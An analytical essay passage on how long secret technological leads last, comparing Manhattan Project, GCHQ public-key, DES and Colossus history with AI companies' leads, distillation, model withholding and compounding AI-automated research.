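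The Soviet Union spent much of the remaining time finding uranium and building reactors. Igor Kurchatov thought uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and so started with much of the knowledge, but it didn't test a bomb until 1952. An AI company's main rivals already own large clusters of chips, so they could use a stolen method much sooner than the Soviet Union could use a stolen bomb design. The period of two months to two years is therefore a better guide to AI than the four years in the table, though it covers only ideas that leaked.

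In Ord's view, one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. A government that began a bomb project risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its program in 1942 and again immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima removed all doubt that a bomb could work.

Official publications also helped the Soviets, once by accident. The first edition of the Smyth Report, the American public account of the Manhattan Project, had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the deletion and realized that the problem was important.

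The American lead in the hydrogen bomb was more a lead in ideas. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel and sets it off. American physicists found this design in early 1951 and tested it in November 1952. Soviet physicists found it in the spring of 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Both countries took about 20 months to get from the idea to the test, so the Soviet Union was three years behind at the test because it had the idea three years later.

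Theft explains less about the hydrogen bomb, because the best-documented Soviet spies had left Los Alamos before the Americans found the design that worked. Soviet physicists knew that the Americans had set off an enormous thermonuclear explosion in 1952. Andrei Sakharov and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to learn about the bomb from its fallout, but a chemist absentmindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Historians still disagree about how much stolen early designs or later fallout contributed.

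Knowing that something is possible doesn't determine how long it takes. According to the years in Ord's table of nuclear tests, China took three years to get from its first fission bomb to its first fusion bomb, Britain took five and France took eight. All three knew from the start that others had succeeded.

### Secrets that needed almost no equipment

The cryptographic cases are closer to AI research methods, because a rival needed no uranium or factories to catch up.

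In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. He had no practical method, and his colleagues spent more than three years looking for one. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, found one in an evening.

His method uses two prime numbers that the receiver keeps secret. Suppose they are 3 and 11. The receiver publishes only their product, 33. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 8. Someone who knows the two primes can calculate that raising this remainder to the 17th power recovers the original number. Here, 8¹⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 2. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody knows a practical way for existing computers to factor a suitable number hundreds of digits long.

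In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while communicating in public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same method in 1976, together with the general idea of public-key cryptography. They had no encryption method like Cocks's, but their work prompted Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT to look for one. In 1977 the three found a more general version of Cocks's method. None of the five is known to have had help from GCHQ's work.

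Outsiders went from the published idea to a working method in about a year, while GCHQ had taken almost four. The MIT group was talented and may have been lucky, but a published idea also reaches far more people who might solve the problem. GCHQ's own search ended quickly once the right person heard about it.

IBM kept its lead much longer. In the early 1970s it designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made DES resistant to it. They kept the attack secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, which already knew about it.

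DES scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the text with part of a secret key and then replaces small groups of bits using fixed tables. Suppose an attacker has DES encrypt two texts that differ in a few chosen bits. If a and b are the same portion of each text and k is the part of the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ marks the positions at which two strings of bits differ. Adding the key leaves the difference between the texts unchanged, so the attacker can follow that difference without knowing the key. The tables do alter it, but some alterations are more likely than others. With enough pairs of texts, the attacker can find some that followed the likely path and use them to work out part of the key. The probabilities multiply from round to round, so a path with a 1-in-4 chance in each round would survive 15 rounds about once in a billion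 pairs. IBM chose its tables to make every such path improbable.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. Their later version against all 16 rounds of DES needed about 140 trillion chosen texts, so it was hardly practical, but some other ciphers proved very weak against the attack. The US government had published the complete design of DES, including its tables, in 1975. Many cryptographers studied the tables, and some suspected a deliberate weakness. A released product can therefore contain the result of a secret idea for 15 years without revealing it.

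### Why some discoveries come quickly

IBM's 16 years might suggest that an AI company could keep a good idea to itself for a very long time. But in 1974 very few people outside governments worked on ciphers. If each group working on a problem has an independent chance h of solving it in a given year, and there are N groups, the average wait is roughly

1 / (N × h)

If each group has a 5% chance per year of finding an idea, the average wait until one of them finds it is about ten years with two groups and about six months with 40. Public cryptography grew rapidly after 1976, so the average wait for a new idea probably fell. The 16-year lead was only over public researchers. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many foreign agencies had found the same attack.

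The chance of independent discovery also rises sharply when a missing piece of knowledge becomes public. Ord describes how, between 1933 and 1938, two physicists thought of a neutron chain reaction. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realized within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

Leading AI companies work on similar problems and draw on the same published research, and staff who change employers carry ideas between them. Most of their discoveries are therefore more like the nuclear chain reaction in 1939 than differential cryptanalysis in 1974. Ideas that show their value only in very large experiments could be an exception. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains as training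 compute grows. Only a few companies can run such large experiments, so few could make these discoveries independently.

### How quickly other developers match released models

The best measurements of how AI capabilities spread compare closed models with open ones, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher outright.

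The gap averaged 8 index points. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, so four months is at the low end of what the data support. Closed models also tend to do relatively better on private tests, which developers can't tune their models to. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

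In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long open models take to match leading closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

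Other tests show similar delays. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks in October.

The best-known case of catching up involves OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, above the preview's 135.8 but below the 142.7 of the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek had not caught up with OpenAI, but it had passed the preview much faster than open models matched GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that they took more than a year to do so.

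OpenAI didn't publish its training method for o1 and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. But the release proved that the approach worked, and several developers followed within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first runner did. It also says that academics with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

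Open developers usually have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A rival with as much compute as the leader should catch up sooner. On Epoch AI's index, Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 and lost it again 23 days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, led for 47 days before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it. These lead changes are partly noise because the scores are close, and companies may time their releases to respond to a rival's.

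### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation helps weaker developers catch up. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It may discard the wrong ones, then trains its own weaker model, the student, to predict the rest word by word. In the original form of the technique, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually get only the text, which carries less information but often works well enough.

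Distillation can require little text. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $60,000. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that OpenAI has similarly suggested that R1 was distilled from o1.

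A smaller model distilled from a larger one doesn't learn everything the larger one can do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models and tested them on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. "Active parameters" in the table are the numbers a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
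| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on other tasks.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may be an example. It scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, about what the best closed models had scored in February or March. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse than the newest closed models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could explain the gap if the teacher model had refused to answer questions about hacking, since a student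 model can't copy answers it never gets. But a model that is several months behind overall should also be worse than the newest ones at hacking, so the result is weak evidence of distillation.

Distillation requires extensive access to the teacher model. If a company keeps a model internal, rivals can't query it. They can train on work the company publishes, such as mathematical proofs, but 500 proofs of 20,000 tokens each would total only 10 million tokens, or 0.25% of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. A finished proof also leaves out most of the reasoning that led to it.

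### Leads that release dates don't show

All these delays run from one public release to another, so they don't measure how far open models are behind a company's best internal model. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason. If a company starts using a model in January and releases it in July, and an open model matches it in November, the public delay is four months even though the company had a ten-month lead.

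Withholding a model for longer can even make the gap look smaller. If the company waits until September to release the model and the open developers still match it in November, the measured delay falls to two months, although the real lead is still ten. The fall in AISI's estimate from 2025 to 2026 could mean that open developers were catching up, that the leaders were releasing their models later, or both. But if the open developers depend on distilling the new model, a later release will delay them too.

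OpenAI's reasoning models show how much of a lead can be hidden. The work behind the Q* rumors of November 2023 apparently led to o1. If OpenAI already had the main idea by then, its lead over DeepSeek lasted at least 14 months, and only the last four came after the release of o1-preview.

### What withholding a model prevents

Keeping a model internal prevents distillation and also protects it against other attacks through the public service. AI Frontiers reports that researchers recovered whole sections of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. In the same article, Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on AI security, says nobody has a reliable way to connect a system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights.

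Theft remains possible. An insider with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights, even though the files are large, and hackers can attack a company's internal network whether or not it sells the model. A thief with a copy could also query the model without limit and distill it.

Withholding a discovery doesn't stop rivals from making it themselves. The company can keep them from learning that something is possible, but only if it also keeps quiet about results such as a famous proof or a doubled rate of progress.

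Sharing a model with a few customers gives partial protection, since the company can watch how they use it and cut them off. But some of those customers may be rivals, as Google and Microsoft were with Claude Mythos Preview.

Developers with little compute lose the most when a leading company withholds its models, because they depend more on distillation. Rivals with large clusters and strong research teams lose much less and are also the most likely to find the same methods themselves. Withholding therefore probably lengthens a company's lead over open models more than its lead over its closest competitors.

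## Whether compounding research can enlarge a secret lead

Test data from early atomic bombs helped physicists improve later ones, but people had to design each new weapon themselves. A better AI model can write code and plan experiments for its own successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this creates a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are best placed to extend their lead. If so, a hidden lead could grow with time, and past secret leads, which all ended, would be a poor guide to it.

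Progress in a few older technologies did make further progress easier. British codebreakers in the Second World War often guessed part of a message from another they had already read, so each success helped with the next. But they could lose this advantage suddenly. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to its U-boats' Enigma machines in February 1942, Britain could read hardly any of the U-boats' messages for ten months.

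Engineers have used computers to design computers since the 1950s, and nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand. Even so, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping chip density doubling at its usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better tools made up for only part of the growing difficulty. Chip companies could buy fast computers and design software from the same suppliers, so using computers to design better computers helped the whole industry more than it helped any one leader. But an AI company that keeps its best model internal has a research tool its rivals can't buy.

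### An equation for the lead

A simple equation shows what compounding would have to overcome:

dL/dt = (s − f) − kL

L is the leader's lead, measured in months of progress at the old rate. The leader's own research moves at speed s and the follower's at speed f, both as multiples of the old rate. Each month the follower also makes up a fraction k of the lead through diffusion, which includes theft, copying, independent discovery and hiring. The numbers below only illustrate how the equation behaves.

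Suppose the leader doubles its speed (s = 2), the follower does not (f = 1), and k is 0.25. Each month, the leader gains a month of lead but loses a quarter of the lead it already has. The lead reaches 2 months after about 12 weeks and levels off at 4 months, where the gain equals the loss. If k were 0.05, the lead would be about 9 months after the first year and would take years to get close to its limit of 20 months.

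Diffusion also makes the follower faster. With the lead steady at 4 months, the follower gets one month of progress per month from its own work and another from the leader's, so it too is improving at twice the old rate. If it releases its models promptly, the public will see the acceleration in the follower's products, even if the leader releases nothing.

So far the leader's speed advantage has been constant. With compounding, the advantage depends on the lead itself, because a company that is further ahead has better AI to do its research. If each month of lead adds c to the difference in speed, then s − f = cL and

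dL/dt = (c − k)L

The lead now grows only if c is greater than k. If k is 0.25, the lead doubles about every 4.6 months when c is 0.4 and halves in the same time when c is 0.1.

A leader may also have a fixed advantage, such as more chips. The table shows how a 4-month lead would change over a year if k is 0.25.

| c | Lead after 12 months, from compounding alone | Lead after 12 months, with a fixed speed advantage of 1 as well |
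|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 months | 4 months |
| 0.1 | 0.7 months | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 2 months | 11 months |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 16 months |
| 0.4 | 24 months | 58 months |

Compounding can therefore matter even when c is below k. When c is 0.2, compounding can't sustain a lead by itself, but it nearly triples the lead of a company that also has more chips. The figures in the last row are unrealistic, because a leader that far ahead would have to do research many times faster than its rival, and something would probably limit its speed before then.

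### Returns to research

In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI took over all research on its own software. More efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. But the easiest improvements are found first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

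The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest version, where AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. If r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is exactly 1, they take six months each. If r is 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months. So even with research fully automated, software progress accelerates by feeding on itself only if r is greater than 1.

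Of two companies with equal staff and chips, the one ahead has better AI but has also used up more of the easy ideas. It moves faster than its rival only if the advantage of better AI outweighs the shortage of easy ideas, so c is positive only when progress can accelerate without extra staff or chips. For the lead to grow, c must also exceed k.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the idea to research that AI has only partly automated. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps improving faster and faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute. This requires

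return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. For the last term, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 1/6.5 (about 15%) more productive.

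They estimate that each point actually raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude, which is roughly what sixteen successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

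Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, so the true figure would be below 9%. But the calculation is very rough. It combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, and the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency increases tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it.

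Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

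In a newer survey, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain. That gain would meet the 15% threshold only if their best model were less than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points above it, and Anthropic has trained several stronger models since, so the survey probably doesn't change the result.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled allows a crude estimate of c. The company's speed rose from 1 to about 2 during a year in which it made as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at its old speed. If AI caused 80% of the increase, each of those 24 months of progress added about 0.03 to Anthropic's speed. If the speed climbed steadily from 1 to 3, averaging 2 over the year, the same 80% share gives about 0.07. Both estimates of c are probably too high, because Anthropic also added staff and chips.

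At 0.07, compounding alone would enlarge a lead only if diffusion alone would take more than about 10 months to halve it. At 0.03, diffusion would have to take almost two years. Few leads over close competitors seem that durable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On these numbers, compounding in 2026 at most slowed the loss of a lead over a close rival, and probably did less.

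This could change quickly, because c rises as AI gets better at research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She works at METR but did not take part in the study of Anthropic. She herself calls the extrapolation naive, and it assumes that the speedup will keep compounding, which is the point in dispute.

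Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two METR staff members who contributed to the economic model, discuss the work in a July note published by METR (2026). They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

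### Limited compute for experiments

Researchers, human or AI, need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Even a million AI researchers couldn't test their ideas if their company had no spare chips. Experiments already dominate research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a product.

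The size of this problem depends on how well one input can replace the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes the research staff 10 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If compute also rises 10-fold, progress becomes 10 times as fast. If instead every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, extra labor is useless once the chips are busy. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. One attempt to measure how far labor can replace compute, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

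Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, and that Anthropic's acceleration partly reflects such purchases. When he counts these purchases separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't contradict his argument, because compute for experiments can grow at a different rate.

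The source of a speedup matters for a secret lead because a speedup that comes from the AI itself can compound and is harder to see than one that comes from buying chips. Buying chips gives a fixed advantage that rivals can match by buying their own, and the spending appears in the company's accounts.

Better algorithms may also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If a company has A = 100 and T = 10, its capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises above 100. A company could secretly improve its algorithms a great deal and get no benefit from most of the improvement until it had more chips.

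Secrecy can make the shortage worse. In the economic model, better AI brings in revenue, which buys more compute, which leads to better AI. A company that keeps its best model internal gives up some of that revenue and so weakens the loop, though one with enough cash may not feel the effect for a year or two.

The usual reply to the compute objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, so AI that chooses better experiments would make more progress with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of decisions about AI research, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the comparison covered individual decisions, and a company can't yet tell how often the same judgment would succeed over a whole research program.

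METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog quotes METR as saying it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months, though METR was not confident in this. The finding doesn't contradict that of Cunningham and colleagues, because research can have no obvious bottleneck while the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without more staff and chips.

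### Ideas that get harder to find

AI may speed up research mainly by finding the easy improvements sooner. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an orchard robot that quickly picks the low apples but leaves people to climb for the high ones. A company that gets such an agent will make fast progress at first, but that progress is a poor guide to how much the agent will speed up later research.

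Progress can also stall if AI helps with only one part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, so training overall is only 1.8 times as efficient. Making the same stage another 10 times as efficient raises the overall gain to just under 2 times. Some kinds of improvement also have a fixed limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double that.

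Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and expect AI to cause some. During a spurt, the leader would have a large speed advantage. Once that advantage disappeared, the lead would shrink as rivals found or copied the same improvements, much as it does in the equation when s falls back to f.

The counterargument is that a new model may find improvements that were out of reach for the previous one. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but it could see only what had happened up to October 2026, and a temporary acceleration looks the same as a lasting one until it ends.

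Even a lasting acceleration may be narrow. AI improves fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. A company's models could pull far ahead at improving algorithms while getting better at other work, such as running a business, at an ordinary pace. Such a lead would compound inside the laboratory and give outsiders few signs of it.

### Followers that automate their own research

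The example with f = 1 assumes that the follower gets no help from AI, which is no longer true of the leading companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all the major American laboratories as automating large parts of their research and engineering. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

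If k stays at 0.25 while the leader moves at 2 and the follower at 1.6, the lead levels off at 1.6 months instead of 4. A large acceleration across the industry can therefore leave the gap between companies almost unchanged.

This reply is limited because the follower's AI is worse than the leader's. If research speed depends on AI quality, the leader keeps some advantage as long as it stays ahead, and c measures that advantage. The follower's use of AI makes s − f smaller but doesn't remove the compounding. Cunningham and colleagues warn that strong enough feedback could turn even a small gap in technical skill between two developers into a large gap in capability.

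Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If the lead was six months and Anthropic lost half of it in those four months, k would be about 0.17, assuming the companies' own research moved equally fast. But Amodei may have meant a lead in products that customers could buy. Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research during those months, so its internal lead may have shrunk less.

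Companies can also deliberately weaken the compounding. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei compares such a delay to a control rod in a reactor and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

In the equation, a wait makes research speed depend on the best AI from that long ago. With c at 0.4 and k at 0.25, a 14-day wait for both companies lengthens the lead's doubling time from 4.6 months to about 5.4, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to about 9.5. The lead still grows in both cases because c exceeds k. The rule also works only if companies follow it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Anthropic follows it, and a company hiding its acceleration would have a strong reason to skip the wait.

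### Theft of the automated researcher

Soviet spies stole an atomic bomb design, which their country could use to build bombs. Someone who steals an AI model that does research also gets a means of producing further advances, and can use it immediately if they have the chips to run it.

The equation treats diffusion as a steady leak, but the theft of a model would erase most of the lead at once. Suppose spies have a 2% chance each month of copying the leader's best internal model. On average this adds only 0.02 to k, but the chance of at least one successful theft over three years is about 52%. A lead built slowly through compounding would be exposed to this risk throughout that time, and the model would become more valuable to steal as the lead grew.

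A thief with less compute would soon fall behind again. If AI did all the research and Greenblatt's formula held, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments, and would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed. A thief with as many chips as the leader could keep up. Theft therefore threatens a lead most when the thief is another large AI company or a state with big data centers.

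A company can also make theft harder. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to take specific steps to protect its AI from theft by the time its research was making two years of progress in one. The company announced on 10 November that it had reached that pace. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of the weights, giving up some of its lead to protect the rest.

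### How to measure c and k

To estimate c, a company would have to find out how much a better model speeds up its research when staff and compute stay the same. The cleanest method is to randomly give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress on real problems. Cunningham and colleagues would welcome such a trial. They also suggest randomly varying each team's labor and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

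Under Anthropic's waiting rule, the company has a new model for 14 days before using it for capabilities research. Comparing research output before and after that use begins, across many models, could be another way to estimate how much each one adds. Two weeks is short compared with most research projects, so the estimate would be noisy.

Companies could also publish ordinary business data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to see the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to compute instead of staff. It suggests that governments collect the more sensitive ones in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide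 totals.

Outside analysts can look for compounding in the capability trend. If progress feeds on itself strongly enough, a curve that steepens as capability rises should predict new results better than a straight line. Epoch AI has compared the two, but the acceleration it found came from reasoning models, so a steeper curve does not by itself show that AI was doing the research. The tests behind these trends are also becoming less reliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

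The other number, k, describes how fast rivals catch up through diffusion, so estimating it requires data from at least two companies. Suppose a lead shrinks from 6 months to 5 in a single month. If both companies' own research moved equally fast, diffusion removed 1 month from an average lead of 5.5, and k is about 0.18. If the leader's faster research added half a month to the lead, diffusion removed 1.5 months, and k is about 0.27. Both values fit the same change in the lead, so estimating k also requires knowing how fast each company was moving by itself.

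Evaluators can't estimate k from public release dates, because those dates depend on both the spread of ideas and companies' decisions about when to sell a model. They would need to know when each company first had a given capability internally, and whether the follower discovered the method, copied it or hired someone who knew it. METR has seen the dates and test scores of unreleased models at Anthropic, but it would also need comparable access to one of Anthropic's rivals.

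## What secrecy costs those who keep it

In the equation for a lead, secrecy helps a company by lowering k, the rate at which rivals catch up. But it can also lower s, the speed of the company's own research, because people can't build on work they can't see, or correct its mistakes. Secrecy slowed several past programs in this way, though historians can't say how much Britain lost by keeping the most famous one, Colossus, secret.

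### Colossus after the war

The German high command enciphered its teleprinter messages with a machine that the British called Tunny. Its twelve wheels generated a stream of letters, which the machine added one by one to the letters of the message. To read a message, the codebreakers had to find the wheels' starting positions. The mathematician Bill Tutte had found that the processed message agreed with the right stretch of one part of the stream in about 55% of places, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Copeland's *Colossus* explains that the codebreakers' machine of that name tried one position after another, counted the agreements and printed the counts. It read 5,000 characters a second, and later models processed 25,000.

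The first Colossus started work in February 1944 with about 1,600 electronic valves (vacuum tubes). Many experts thought a machine with so many valves would constantly break down. Thomas Flowers, the Post Office engineer who designed it, knew from telephone equipment that valves lasted a long time if they were left on. Ten machines were running when Germany surrendered.

The authorities then destroyed most of the Colossus machines. According to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, they destroyed eight, and the codebreaking agency dismantled the last two in 1960. Flowers burned the drawings on orders that he later called a terrible mistake. In 1972 the computer scientist Brian Randell asked the prime minister to declassify the machines. Randell (1980) recalls in *The COLOSSUS* that he got only a promise of an official history, which would itself be secret. According to Ward (2013) in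 *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, the veterans Randell wrote to answered in "very guarded terms". The government released the first photographs in October 1975.

ENIAC, an American machine that came into use almost two years after Colossus, got the credit as the first programmable electronic computer. Engineers everywhere could learn from ENIAC that large electronic machines worked. After the war Flowers wanted to build an all-electronic telephone exchange, but secrecy kept him from citing Colossus, his best evidence that it would be reliable.

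But the people who knew about Colossus took their knowledge to later projects. Max Newman, who had run the section that used the machines, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University. In June 1948 the laboratory ran the first program on an electronic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Alan Turing also knew about Colossus when he began designing a computer for the National Physical Laboratory in 1945. The Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust notes that a pilot version ran in 1950 and that English Electric later sold the design as DEUCE. Harry Fensom, one of Flowers's engineers, used Colossus technology in ERNIE, the machine that picked winning numbers for Britain's Premium Bonds.

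Despite the secrecy around Colossus, Britain built the first stored-program computer less than three years after the war. Colossus had no large electronic memory, so it could not have supplied everything that machine needed. Secrecy probably hurt people outside the small group of Colossus veterans, such as British manufacturers who might have invested in computers sooner. Nobody can measure that loss without knowing what they would have built.

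Secrecy also wasted effort during the war. Flowers worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns by the sound of the aircraft. He had known about radar since 1937, so he expected the device to be obsolete before it was finished, but Randell reports that Flowers wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization can be dangerous as well as wasteful. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the Manhattan Project physicist Richard Feynman describes how it nearly caused an accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

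If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, it starts a chain reaction. The Army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much purified uranium at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. Feynman says a solution in water needs less than a tenth as much uranium, perhaps only a hundredth, to start a reaction that could kill people nearby. The Army officers didn't know this, and the plant's staff didn't know what the uranium was for.

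The mistake came to light because the staff kept getting their uranium measurements wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to visit to see why. The Army at first refused, since its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said yes. Feynman visited later and found more hazards, including boxes stacked on both sides of a wall where Segrè had noticed only those on one side.

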